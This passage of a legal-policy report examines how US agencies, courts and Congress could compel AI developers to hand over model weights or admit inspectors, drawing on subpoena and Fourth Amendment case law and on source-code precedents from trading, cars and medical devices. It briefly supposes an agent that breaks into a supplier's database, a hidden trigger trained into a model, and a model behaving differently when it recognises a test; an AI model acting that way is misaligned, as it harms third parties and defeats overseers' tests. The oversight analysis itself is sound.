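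The order rested on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. In *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977), the Supreme Court had upheld an order under the Act requiring a telephone company to help install a device that recorded dialled numbers. The Court reasoned that the company was closely connected to the matter, its help was necessary, and the burden was small, and noted that the company used such devices in its own business.

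Apple argued that it was being told to create a dangerous tool that might be used against other phones. It estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. The FBI then found another way into the phone and dropped the case in March, so no court gave a final answer. In a separate case that February, a magistrate judge in New York refused a similar request for a drug suspect's iPhone. He reasoned that the government was asking a court for a power that Congress had considered and declined to grant.

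An agency that wanted an unprotected model would be in a weaker position than the FBI in one respect. Only a court can issue an order under the All Writs Act, and only to support a case properly before it, so an agency could not invoke the Act simply to test a model. If the agency were already asking a court to enforce a valid subpoena, it could request technical help, but the New York judge's objection would apply with some force because Congress has several model-testing bills before it and has passed none.

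In other respects the agency's position would be stronger. Apple had never made the software the FBI wanted, while AI developers routinely make versions with reduced safeguards for testing. The developer could also keep the unprotected version on its own machines. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards with very little data, so a judge might consider the work modest.

The developer might also raise the First Amendment, as Apple did. In *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) argues that making cloud companies write decryption tools would be compelled speech, because code is expressive and the order would force them to act against their values and their promises to customers. A developer could make the same argument against an order to train its model to answer questions the model had been trained to refuse. The argument is untested, and a court could reply that the government wants a working tool for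 a private test, not a message. Lu accepts that governments may require companies to report objective facts, such as how much computing power a customer has used.

Refusing to create an unprotected version could also backfire, because the agency might then tell the judge that it needs the weights after all so its own staff can remove the safeguards.

### What the recent privacy cases change

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators had obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from his mobile providers without a warrant. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court refused to apply the doctrine to these records because they revealed so much about a person's life and because people could hardly avoid carrying a phone, as the Congressional Research Service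 explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026).

The Court extended this protection in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a man robbed a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to obtain Google's records of phones that had been nearby. The justices held, six to three, that obtaining the records was a search, even though police had asked for records covering only a short period, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). They left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause, as Paul, Weiss notes in a client briefing.

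These decisions change little for a company's own weights. They protect individuals' private lives from exposure, and the Court said in Morton Salt that companies "can claim no equality with individuals in the enjoyment of a right to privacy." A developer that receives a demand for its own weights can also already object that the demand is unreasonable, so it doesn't need to avoid the third-party doctrine.

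An agency might bypass the developer and subpoena the cloud company that stores its weights. The developer could then cite these cases to argue that it did not give up its protection by renting storage. Lu makes a similar argument for customers who encrypt their data, and notes that some cloud companies cannot read files when the customer keeps the keys. An agency might also demand the chat logs of people who used a model. In May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no federal court decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in those logs. Chatrie strengthens users' claim to privacy.

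### Suing before the agency does

Normally a recipient waits for the agency to go to court, but in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026), a unanimous Supreme Court allowed some recipients to sue first. New Jersey's attorney general had demanded donors' names and contact details from a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. Lower courts dismissed the group's lawsuit because no judge had yet ordered the group to comply. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the demand injured the group as soon as it arrived because it could discourage donors.

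The court decided only that the group could sue and did not rule on whether the subpoena was lawful. The ruling also rests on the First Amendment right to associate privately, and King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis* (2026) cautions that the ruling's effect outside the First Amendment is still unsettled. A developer would struggle to argue that a demand for its weights would scare away members or donors. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, which would make an early lawsuit even harder.

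The developer would have a better case if the demand looked like punishment for its opinions. In August 2025 a federal judge in Washington temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on the social network X. The FTC appealed. A developer that received a sweeping subpoena shortly after criticising the administration could make a similar claim, whatever it asked for.

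### The originalist attack

Cato objects more fundamentally to administrative subpoenas, arguing that officials at the country's founding had essentially no power to make private citizens hand over their records. Such subpoenas date from the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, and agencies at first used them sparingly and mostly against corporations. Agencies can demand evidence on mere suspicion, as grand juries can, but no panel of citizens restrains them.

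Justice Samuel Alito, however, argued in his Carpenter dissent that courts at the founding already ordered people to produce documents, and that nobody regarded those orders as searches. His account supports compelled production in general, but it is less helpful to agencies that issue demands without going to a court first.

The Supreme Court has not adopted Cato's position, and Oklahoma Press and Morton Salt remain binding on lower courts. If the justices accepted that most subpoenas are only requests until a judge enforces them, little would change for a frontier developer, because it can already insist on a court order. It would gain much more if they also required probable cause. An agency could still demand a model after a serious incident, but it could rarely justify demanding one that had shown no suspicious behavior.

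### Congressional subpoenas

Congress can investigate AI companies without an agency's help. Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take over both chambers in January 2027. Representative Robert Garcia, who is expected to lead the House oversight committee, summed up his plans on election night as "Lawyer up", according to the National Law Review's *Business Planning Regarding the Coming Congressional Investigations in 2027*. The article predicts that committees will seek documents and testimony on AI safety incidents and model testing. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups have also raised AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents as an oversight topic.

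A congressional subpoena must serve a legislative purpose. In *United States v. Bryan* (1947), a federal trial court in Washington, D.C. explained that Congress may demand information to help it write laws, even though it may not demand the same information to prosecute someone. The material must also be relevant to the subject under investigation.

The Supreme Court restated these limits in *Trump v. Mazars USA* (2020), when House committees wanted President Trump's financial records from his accountants and banks. It added a stricter test for a president's papers, which requires courts to consider, among other things, whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether the subpoena is broader than necessary. Because that test exists to protect one branch of government from another, an AI developer could not invoke it, though it keeps its ordinary constitutional rights.

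A committee considering the FRONTIER Act or the American AI Security Act could easily show a legislative purpose for investigating how developers test their models. It would have more trouble explaining why it needed the weights, because committees have no large computing clusters to run them on and lawmakers can learn more from test reports, incident logs and sworn testimony. House rules let committees subpoena "books, records, correspondence, memoranda, papers, and documents", so a developer could also repeat the argument that weights are a product rather than a document.

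Past demands have focused on written records. Engadget reported that in 2025 the House Judiciary Committee asked 16 technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, for five years of documents and communications about alleged government pressure to censor AI. The request was very broad, but it concerned what people had written about models and their outputs.

A congressional subpoena is harder to challenge in court than an agency subpoena, but it is also harder to enforce. A company generally cannot sue to block one, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975) that the Constitution protects lawmakers from such lawsuits. To contest the subpoena, the company has to refuse to comply and wait for the House or Senate to act. That chamber can vote to hold the company or its executives in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute,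 and in 2027 that department will still answer to President Trump. A statute also lets the Senate ask a court to enforce its subpoenas. The House has no such statute, though it has sued without one.

A developer would have good reason to fight a congressional demand for weights, because the Constitution protects lawmakers from lawsuits over what they disclose in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed the documents in the public record. The Supreme Court later held that he could not be questioned in court about doing so.

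## Could inspectors enter a developer's premises and test a model without a warrant?

No federal statute lets officials enter a frontier developer's premises to test its models. The Fourth Amendment does not authorize entry either, because it only limits official powers. If Congress passed such a statute, inspectors would normally need the developer's consent or a warrant, although a judge could issue the warrant without any sign of wrongdoing. Congress might be able to remove the warrant requirement if it regulated frontier AI as thoroughly as it regulates mining.

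### Why entry needs more than a subpoena

In *Donovan v. Lone Steer, Inc.* (1984), the Supreme Court unanimously held that a federal wage investigator did not need a warrant to enter a motel lobby and serve a subpoena for payroll and sales records. The lobby was open to the public, and the subpoena required the motel to bring its records to an office elsewhere, without letting officials search for them. In earlier cases the Court had required warrants because inspectors had tried to enter private areas without consent.

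An agency could therefore deliver a subpoena to a developer's reception desk but could not enter the server room without a warrant. A company can contest a subpoena before it hands anything over, but an objection made after an inspector has entered cannot undo what the inspector has already seen.

Inspectors might still need a warrant if they tested the model over a network connection. According to the Congressional Research Service, officials carry out a search when they physically intrude on a protected place to get information or when they violate an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. A developer that keeps a model on private servers, open to only some of its staff, has a strong claim to such an expectation. If officials made the developer open a connection on the spot, a court would probably call the test a search.

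### A warrant that needs no suspicion

By default, an occupant can insist that government inspectors get a warrant. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). San Francisco had prosecuted a tenant who refused three times to let housing inspectors into his unit without a warrant during a routine annual inspection of the building. The Court reasoned that without a warrant, an occupant cannot tell whether the law requires the inspection, how far the inspector may go, or whether the inspector has any authority. It applied the rule to business premises the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle*.

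But the Court made these warrants easy to get. Inspectors did not have to believe that a particular building violated the housing code, as long as the city had reasonable grounds for inspecting the area.

The Supreme Court applied the warrant requirement to a business in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978). A federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an Idaho electrical and plumbing company, and its president refused. Nobody had complained about the company, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The safety statute allowed inspections without a warrant, but the Court held this unconstitutional because inspectors had almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when. The agency could get a warrant by showing evidence of a violation, or by showing that it had picked the company under a general plan based on neutral factors, such as how many people worked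 in each industry.

A neutral plan for frontier AI might cover every developer that had trained a model above a certain size, and schedule visits by planned release date. The agency would show the judge its plan and explain why this developer was due for a visit. A plan that singled out a company in a contract dispute with the Pentagon would not be neutral. The warrant would state which model inspectors could test and for how long, and the developer could hold them to those limits. If the visit needed to be a surprise, the agency could apply for the warrant without telling the developer.

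The judge would also have to find that a statute authorised the inspection. CAISI and the NSA could not get a warrant today by citing Executive Order 14409, which creates only a voluntary system.

### The exception for closely regulated industries

The Supreme Court allowed warrantless inspections of liquor sellers in 1970 and gun dealers in 1972, and extended the exception to mining in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). In that case, a federal inspector returned to a Wisconsin quarry company to see whether it had corrected 25 violations. After about an hour, the company's president told him to stop until he had a warrant.

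The Court ruled for the government. Mining had a notorious record of accidents, and the statute limited the inspectors' discretion by setting a minimum number of visits and requiring published safety standards. If an owner refused entry, inspectors could not force their way in. The government had to sue, and the owner could ask the judge to protect any special privacy interest. In one earlier mining case, a court had ordered inspectors to keep the company's trade secrets confidential.

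Six years later, in *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen cars. It set out three conditions for warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business:

1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Warrantless inspections are necessary to make the regulation work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant. It must tell owners to expect regular inspections, and limit their time, place and scope.

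The most recent major case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked, and police could arrest an owner who refused. The Court struck down the rule 5–4. It held that, unless officials have consent, a warrant, an emergency or some other exception, a business must have the chance to put its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it faces a penalty. The city argued that hotels were a closely regulated industry, but the Court said it had recognised only four such industries in 45 years, and that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed a comparable risk to the public.

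Rory Little wrote on SCOTUSblog that Patel appears to limit the exception to "intrinsically dangerous" industries. Lower courts have treated the list of four as open to additions. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that California massage parlours were closely regulated. But in *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit held that the medical profession was not, although doctors need a licence and must follow many rules.

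### Could Congress add frontier AI to the list?

Frontier AI would not qualify as a closely regulated industry today. Developers need no general licence to train or release a model. They must comply with export controls, consumer protection law and some state disclosure rules, but the Supreme Court held in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* that similar general requirements did not make hotels closely regulated.

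A new statute could change this even without a long history of regulation. Quarries had come under federal safety inspection only in 1966, but the majority in Dewey said the question ultimately turned on how pervasive and regular the regulation was. Otherwise, it reasoned, the government could never inspect a new and dangerous industry, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. In Burger, the Court accepted fairly recent rules because car junkyards were themselves fairly recent. It added that New York had long regulated junkyards in general. The government would have trouble finding an equivalent for AI, since most software has never needed official approval.

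Justice Potter Stewart objected in Dewey that Congress could now call any industry dangerous, regulate it heavily, and so take away its members' constitutional protection. Owners who already ran quarries could hardly have consented to inspections that Congress imposed later. Today's AI developers could make the same argument. The Stanford Law School commentary *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) invites readers to regard this part of the doctrine as tautological, since it uses existing regulation to justify more intrusion.

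Patel partly answers the question. The justices thought Los Angeles was wise not to argue that the register rule itself made hotels closely regulated. A law that only authorized inspections of AI developers would probably not make them closely regulated either. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which mainly requires developers to take part in a testing program, would be a weak basis for warrantless entry. A law that also licensed developers and set detailed security and testing standards would be a much stronger one.

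The government would also have to persuade a court that frontier AI is dangerous enough to justify inspections without a warrant. Congress had extensive evidence of accidents when it authorized such inspections of mines. For AI, it could cite the agents that hacked into public systems in 2026, but the gravest harms are still predictions. Judges often defer to Congress on such questions, so a detailed statute would have a reasonable chance of meeting the first condition in Burger.

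The second condition would be harder to meet. Congress found that mine owners could easily hide hazards if they knew an inspector was coming. Los Angeles made a similar argument about hotels falsifying their registers, but the Court replied that police could get a warrant without notifying the hotel, or guard the register until a hearing.

A developer could swap one set of weights for another with a few commands, which is a reason to inspect without notice. But a routine test before release usually involves weeks of preparation, and the agency could get a warrant in that time. The case for warrantless entry is stronger for security checks. If staff had left a server room unlocked or copied weights to an unapproved machine, the developer could fix the problem within minutes of a warning.

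### Frequency, scope and notice

To meet the third condition, the statute would have to provide most of the protections of a warrant. The table compares the mining law and the hotel rule with one possible statute for frontier AI.

| | Mine safety law | Los Angeles hotel rule | Possible frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least four visits a year to underground mines and two to surface mines | Whenever an officer asked | One test before each major release and two security visits a year |
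| Scope | Compliance with published safety standards | Guest registers | Compliance with published security standards, and listed tests on the developer's machines |
| Warning of a visit | Forbidden | Not required | Ten days for a test, none for a security visit |
| If the business refuses | Government sues for access, and may impose a civil fine | Arrest, with up to six months in jail | Government sues for access, and the release waits for the ruling |
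| Supreme Court's decision | Upheld | Struck down | None |

Mine owners get no warning of a particular visit, but they know from the statute that inspectors will come and what they will look for. An AI law could do the same by fixing the number of visits and publishing the types of test, while keeping the test questions secret.

The law should expressly let inspectors run the model and, if necessary, fine-tune it, because a developer could argue that a power to "inspect" covers only looking at equipment and records. It should also bar inspectors from removing the weights. Hosted testing is enough for most purposes, and a power to remove a copy would make the inspections harder to defend as limited in scope. Entry alone would probably not be a taking, since the Supreme Court in *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021) largely exempted health and safety inspections from its rule on physical invasions.

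States can give businesses more protection than the federal Constitution does. New York's highest court rejected the closely regulated industry exception under the state constitution in *People v. Scott* (1992). If New York added inspections to its AI law, its officials might need warrants even where federal inspectors did not.

### Resident inspectors and embedded evaluators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors full-time at every operating commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. Its rules require the operator to give them free office space and the same access as regular employees, subject to security and safety checks. Staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Mine inspectors make visits at irregular intervals, as little as five days apart, to the mines that release the largest amounts of explosive gas.

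Frontier developers could host inspectors in the same way. An inspector who worked there every day could examine checkpoints and internal models that an occasional visitor would miss. But a nuclear inspector can compare a plant with its licence and detailed technical rules, and AI has few agreed standards of this kind. Until officials write some, a resident inspector would have to decide what counts as a violation, which is the sort of discretion the Supreme Court condemned in Barlow's.

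Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers voluntarily accept embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to doing so without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

A developer's consent removes most of the Fourth Amendment problem. In Barlow's, the Court noted that employees may report what they see in their daily work and that the government may use that information, but that an inspector without a warrant has no more right to enter than the public. An embedded evaluator would see close to what an employee sees. Whether the evaluator could report it to the government would depend mainly on the agreement with the developer, which might include a duty of confidentiality.

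If the government chose the evaluators and directed their work, however, a court might treat them as government agents. The Fourth Amendment would then apply to any search that went beyond what the developer had agreed to. Lu raises a similar possibility for cloud companies that monitor their customers for the government and have no independent reason to do so.

A developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can normally withdraw its consent, perhaps just as they find something serious. A contract could require several months' notice, but if the developer broke it, a court might award damages rather than order the company to let the evaluators back in. A nuclear operator that shut out its resident inspectors, by contrast, would put its licence at risk. Embedded evaluators can therefore provide as much insight as resident inspectors while the developer cooperates, but they are much less dependable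 in a dispute.

### When a crime could give investigators the weights

Under Burger, inspectors may use evidence of a crime that they come across during a valid inspection. Detectives who set out to find such evidence still need a criminal search warrant and cannot avoid it by calling their search an inspection.

To get a criminal warrant, investigators must show probable cause, which the Supreme Court described in *Illinois v. Gates* (1983) as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place. The owner need not be a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Court allowed police to search a student newspaper for photographs of people who had attacked officers at a demonstration. The FBI could therefore search an AI developer for evidence against one of its customers.

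Take again the example of Model A, the unreleased model whose agent broke into a supplier's database. To obtain the weights, the FBI would have to show three things:

- **A probable crime.** Federal hacking law mainly punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. A customer who told the agent to break in may have committed a crime, as may an employee who did so. If no person intended the break-in, there may have been no crime at all. Investigators would not have to know the answer at the start, but they would need facts that made a crime reasonably likely.
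- **A reason to expect evidence in the weights.** Server logs would usually be the best evidence of who gave the instructions. The weights would matter if investigators suspected that someone had trained a hidden trigger into the model, or needed to find out whether it would break into a database without being told to.
- **A specific file.** The warrant should identify the version that ran during the break-in, for example by its digital fingerprint. A warrant for every model and checkpoint the developer owned would come close to the "general, exploratory rummaging" that, as the Congressional Research Service notes, the ban on general warrants is meant to prevent.

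Federal criminal procedure rules let agents with a valid warrant copy electronic files and examine them later, so the FBI could obtain a full copy of the weights before the developer had a chance to object. If a model were still attacking other computers, officers could enter without a warrant to stop it, but they would need another legal basis to stay and run tests once the danger had passed.

None of this would support routine testing. An unreleased model that has harmed no one gives investigators no probable cause, and a model's ability to help with hacking is not in itself evidence of a crime. A warrant for evidence of one break-in would not authorise the FBI to pass the weights to CAISI to test what information the model could provide about biological weapons.

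The law is less clear about how long investigators could keep their copy. In *United States v. Ganias*, Army investigators copied an accountant's hard drives under a warrant for evidence about his clients and kept all the files. More than two years later, the government got a second warrant and searched the files for evidence that he had evaded tax. A panel of the federal appeals court in New York held in 2014 that this violated the Fourth Amendment. In 2016 the full court upheld his conviction because the agents had acted in good faith, without deciding whether they should have kept the files.

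## What happened when regulators sought companies' source code in finance, vehicles and medical devices?

Regulators have sought access to secret commercial software for years, and their experience is the closest guide to how companies might respond to a demand for model weights. American financial regulators met fierce resistance when they proposed to inspect trading firms' code without a subpoena. Vehicle and medical device regulators have met less resistance, mostly because they either examined code after a product had failed or had the power to keep the product off the market. In the Volkswagen case, road tests exposed the emissions cheating before outsiders had analysed the software.

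### Regulation AT

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees American futures markets, where computers now place most orders. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the prices of shares and stock index futures collapsed and recovered within minutes. Two years later, a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

In December 2015 the CFTC proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Firms that traded by algorithm would have to keep a "source code repository" containing every version they used in live trading, with a record of who had changed it, when and why. Any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could see the code on request, according to WilmerHale's *CFTC Proposes Regulations for Automated Trading* (2015). The CFTC had previously obtained code in fewer situations, and firms had often negotiated the conditions of access.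 The proposal placed code under the CFTC's general recordkeeping rule. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, noted that this would let officials see code during ordinary examinations.

Most of the industry accepted that the CFTC sometimes needed to see code. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, supported a duty to preserve it. But The Trade's *US automated trading rules cause uproar* reports that the association objected to officials being able to look at code without alleging any wrongdoing. Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-speed traders, complained that officials could take code off the premises and show it to outside consultants. In *A “Source” of Serious Concern*, he also pointed to secrets stolen from the NSA, which is far better funded than the CFTC.

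Other critics doubted that the code would help. The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), the revised proposal, summarises comments that officials would not understand the code or could not explain a trading fault from code alone. Knight Capital's losses support the second point. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a technician had failed to install new code on one of the firm's eight servers, which accidentally activated an old function. An official who read only the new code would have missed this. But the advocacy group Better Markets called the code provisions the most important part of the rule. It argued that without them, regulators would have to reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data, which would be impossible.

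The CFTC made some concessions in November 2016. It would obtain code only through a subpoena or a "special call", a demand its market oversight division could issue without suspecting a violation. The commissioners would have to approve either one. The division could read the code at the firm, receive it on secure storage or on a computer with no network connection, or transfer it to the CFTC's systems. Firms would also have to keep activity logs for five years, which addressed the complaint about missing context.

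The revised definition of source code also included the "parameters used to carry out the trading". The CFTC did not mention neural networks, but on a natural reading, a firm that traded with one would have had to preserve its weights. An agency that wants weights can define its terms this way to avoid much of the kind of argument raised by the EU AI Act's wording.

The commissioners approved the revision by two votes to one, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Source Code Proposal Raises Grave Concerns*. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a Republican who later became the CFTC's chairman, dissented. Giancarlo (2016) stressed in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that the CFTC could already subpoena code. A subpoena lets the owner contest the scope, timing and manner of the demand, he wrote, while a special call would leave all of that to the agency. The special call would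 also be no faster, since both required a vote of the commissioners.

The CFTC replied that subpoenas were for investigating suspected violations, whereas its market oversight staff might need code only to understand a disruption. That is a reason for a second procedure, but it does not explain why that procedure should give the owner less chance to object. Giancarlo also noted that nothing would stop the oversight staff from passing code to the enforcement division, which could then avoid the subpoena process.

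Giancarlo also had a more practical complaint, about security. The CFTC had listed the confidentiality laws that already bound its staff, but it had not promised to read code only at the firm or offline, or to return it afterwards. He wanted such promises in the rule. He wrote that the existing special call process had led to inadvertent disclosures of confidential information, though he did not say that any of it was code.

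The CFTC's rule would also have held a firm responsible if a vendor refused to produce the source code for trading software the firm licensed. Many firms license such software from vendors that keep the code secret from them. A company that uses a frontier model through an API would be in the same position if an agency asked it for the weights.

In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw all of its proposed Regulation AT. CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) rejects making firms divulge source code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan a "likely unconstitutional" overreach. The two dissenters mainly wanted to save the rest of the proposal, and one of them, Dan Berkovitz, conceded that parts of it "may have been a bridge too far". Regulation AT never took effect, so it led to no inspections, findings or leaks. The episode therefore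 can't show whether reading code makes markets safer, though it is good evidence of what an industry will fight.

### The SEC's version of the dispute

The SEC, which oversees stock markets, does not need a subpoena to examine the records of the brokers and investment advisers it regulates. In October 2017 Representative Sean Duffy introduced a bill that would have barred SEC staff from obtaining source code through examination requests, or early in an investigation before they had authority to issue subpoenas, according to Proskauer's *US House Bill Aims to Curtail SEC Staff's Ability*.

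Duffy was worried about the SEC storing trading code. Hackers had broken into its filing system in 2016, and he told the House that a collection of code there would be "one-stop shopping for hackers". Congressional Record's *TRID Improvement Act of 2017* (2018), a transcript of the debate, shows that he was content for officials to read code at the firm and wanted to require a subpoena only if they took it away. His bill did not make this distinction clear. It said the SEC could not compel anyone "to produce or furnish" code without a subpoena, and Maxine Waters, who led the opposition, read those words as a ban on inspecting it at all.

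Consumer Federation of America's *Vote NO on H.R. 3978, the “TRID Improvement Act”* (2018) warned that the bill would leave the SEC unable to respond quickly to another flash crash. Americans for Financial Reform, another advocacy group, objected that examiners would have to wait until the damage was done. The second objection is stronger, because a regulator that can see code only while investigating a violation cannot use it to prevent one.

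Routine examinations can also expose problems before anyone reads the code. In 2009, managers at the investment firm AXA Rosenberg learned of a coding error that had disabled part of their risk-control model, and they concealed it. According to the SEC, they disclosed the error only after hearing that an examination was coming in 2010. The firm later paid $242 million in compensation and penalties.

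The House passed the package containing Duffy's bill 271 to 145, according to Bloomberg's *House Votes to Require SEC Subpoena for Traders' Source Code*. A Senate version followed in December 2018 but received no vote, according to Bill Sponsor's *Protection of Source Code Act*. The most recent proposal, U.S. Congress' *H.R. 6161* (2025), is milder and would require the SEC to adopt data protection policies for what it receives from investment advisers. An earlier draft (U.S. Congress, 2025) would have required those policies to cover when the SEC requests proprietary information, which staff may see it and how the agency protects it. David Scott co-sponsored Duffy's bill and introduced H.R. 6161, so some of the lawmakers who wanted to restrict access now seem willing to accept it with better security.

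### Toyota's throttle

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can demand records from carmakers, issue subpoenas and inspect factories when it investigates a safety defect. Its statute does not mention source code. In 2010, after drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own, members of Congress asked whether the electronic throttle was to blame. NHTSA had few software specialists, so it asked NASA for help.

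Toyota cooperated, so NHTSA did not have to test its powers in court. NASA's engineers reportedly read the code at a Toyota site in California instead of taking a copy back to their own laboratories. They analysed more than 280,000 lines over about ten months. They used automated tools to search for common programming errors and built mathematical models to check whether certain combinations of events could open the throttle. They also tested vehicles and parts, for example by exposing cars to strong electromagnetic fields.

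NASA reported in early 2011 that it had found no electronic flaw capable of causing the dangerous high-speed incidents, but it cautioned that the lack of proof did not rule out the electronics as a cause. NHTSA said the known defects were sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedals. NHTSA published the report with redactions to protect Toyota's confidential information. No leak of the code from the study is publicly known.

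Experts who later examined the software for people suing Toyota reached a harsher conclusion. In *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013), an Oklahoma case about a fatal crash in a 2005 Camry, the embedded software engineer Michael Barr testified that corruption of a single bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle, and that the car's safety mechanisms might not catch it. His team had worked for many months in a guarded room in Maryland with no internet connection. They also had code that NASA had not seen, for a second chip that monitored the first.

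Barr also testified that NASA had believed the main processor's memory could detect and correct such errors, but that in the 2005 Camry it could not. If he was right, NASA had read the code correctly but relied on a false description of the hardware. The jury found against Toyota and awarded $3 million, and the company settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The verdict did not prove Barr's theory, because he could not show that this failure had occurred in the crash and jurors did not have to say which defect they blamed.

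A National Research Council panel concluded in 2012 that NHTSA's decision to close its investigation was justified, but warned that the agency needed more expertise in electronics. NHTSA had access to the code only because the manufacturer agreed, and it needed engineers on loan from another agency to understand it.

### Volkswagen's exhaust

A carmaker cannot sell a new model in the United States without a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets emissions limits. To get one, the carmaker must submit test results and disclose any software that weakens the emissions controls in normal driving. Volkswagen obtained certificates for its diesel cars by concealing such software. The software detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory, ran the emissions controls fully during the test, and cut them back on the road.

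Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between Volkswagen's road and laboratory emissions in 2013 without seeing any code. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, had hired them to measure emissions from three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, while the third car, a BMW, mostly met it. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

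Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year and recalled cars for a software update that did not solve the problem. After California tested the cars again, the EPA and California refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, and the company admitted in September 2015 that it had installed a "defeat device". The regulators got this admission by withholding a certificate the company needed, without seizing its source code.

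Code analysis then showed how the cheating worked. *How They Did It* (Contag, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined about 900 versions of engine-computer software and found a possible defeat device in more than 400. Volkswagen's program compared time and distance driven with the pattern of an official test, and its engineers had disguised the function as engine-noise control. The researchers worked with compiled software, which a machine can run but a person cannot easily read. They also used leaked technical documents that had been circulating among people who modify cars. There is no sign that the documents came from a regulator.

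Road tests showed that the cars behaved differently outside the laboratory. The code allowed investigators to find out why and helped them identify other affected car models. Investigators could likewise use tests to detect that a language model behaves differently when it recognises a test, then look for the reason in its weights, though it would be harder to find there than in code.

### Infusion pumps and the FDA

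The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the strongest position of the three, because most medical devices that pose more than a low risk need its clearance or approval before sale. It does not normally ask for source code. In its June 2023 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the software, its requirements and architecture, an analysis of what could go wrong, test results and a list of known unresolved bugs. If a failure could cause death or serious injury, the FDA also expects a detailed design specification and more extensive test records. Since 2023, makers of internet-connected devices have also had to list their devices' software components.

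In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers of devices that use machine learning to describe the model, its training data and its performance on different groups of patients. Here too the FDA relies on the manufacturer's account and tests, but it can ask further questions or refuse the application.

Between 2005 and 2009 the FDA received about 56,000 reports of problems with infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids into a patient's body. The reports included more than 500 deaths, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Some pumps registered a single keystroke twice, so a nurse could enter a much larger dose than intended. The FDA's engineers had already begun to analyse device software with the kind of automated tools NASA used on Toyota's code. In April 2010, in response to the problems with pumps, the agency offered to check manufacturers' code with such tools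 before they applied for clearance.

Manufacturers that accepted the offer gave the FDA a copy of their code, which its staff could analyse in their own laboratory. The agency has published little about the defects it found in particular companies' code or how long it kept the copies. No leak of pump code from the FDA is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that such copies are safe because few reviews are known.

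The FDA's inspectors have less power over code than its reviewers. They can enter factories and copy many of the design and complaint records that manufacturers must keep. Their broadest power over records covers only "restricted" devices and excludes some research data. In *Becton, Dickinson & Co. v. FDA* (1978), a federal appeals court in New York refused to let inspectors use that power for prescription devices that the agency had not formally restricted. The FDA could argue that finished code is part of a device's design records, but an inspector on a visit of a few days could hardly analyse several hundred thousand lines. A reviewer can ask for more evidence and wait for it while the manufacturer loses sales.

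### From code to weights

Companies resisted most when an agency sought permanent access to source code without giving a specific reason or letting the owner object first. They were more willing to preserve code, show it after an incident or submit it for product approval. AI developers would probably respond similarly to demands for weights. But an unreleased model has usually caused no incident, so the best precedents for testing it are the approval systems of the EPA and the FDA. Both systems rest on statutes that forbid sales without approval, and no such statute covers frontier models.

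A regulator that reads code can sometimes trace a fault to a particular line and tell the company to change it. Testers cannot do this with weights, and running a model may show them that it misbehaves but not why. NASA's team could also do much of its work on ordinary computers, whereas testing a frontier model takes racks of specialised chips.

Just as NASA needed an accurate account of the hardware in the Toyota case, a model tester needs to know which version of the model is running, and with which instructions, tools and safeguards. A company can misreport these details without meaning to deceive anyone. The fingerprint checks and complete logs discussed earlier would serve the same purpose as the log files that the CFTC added to its proposal.

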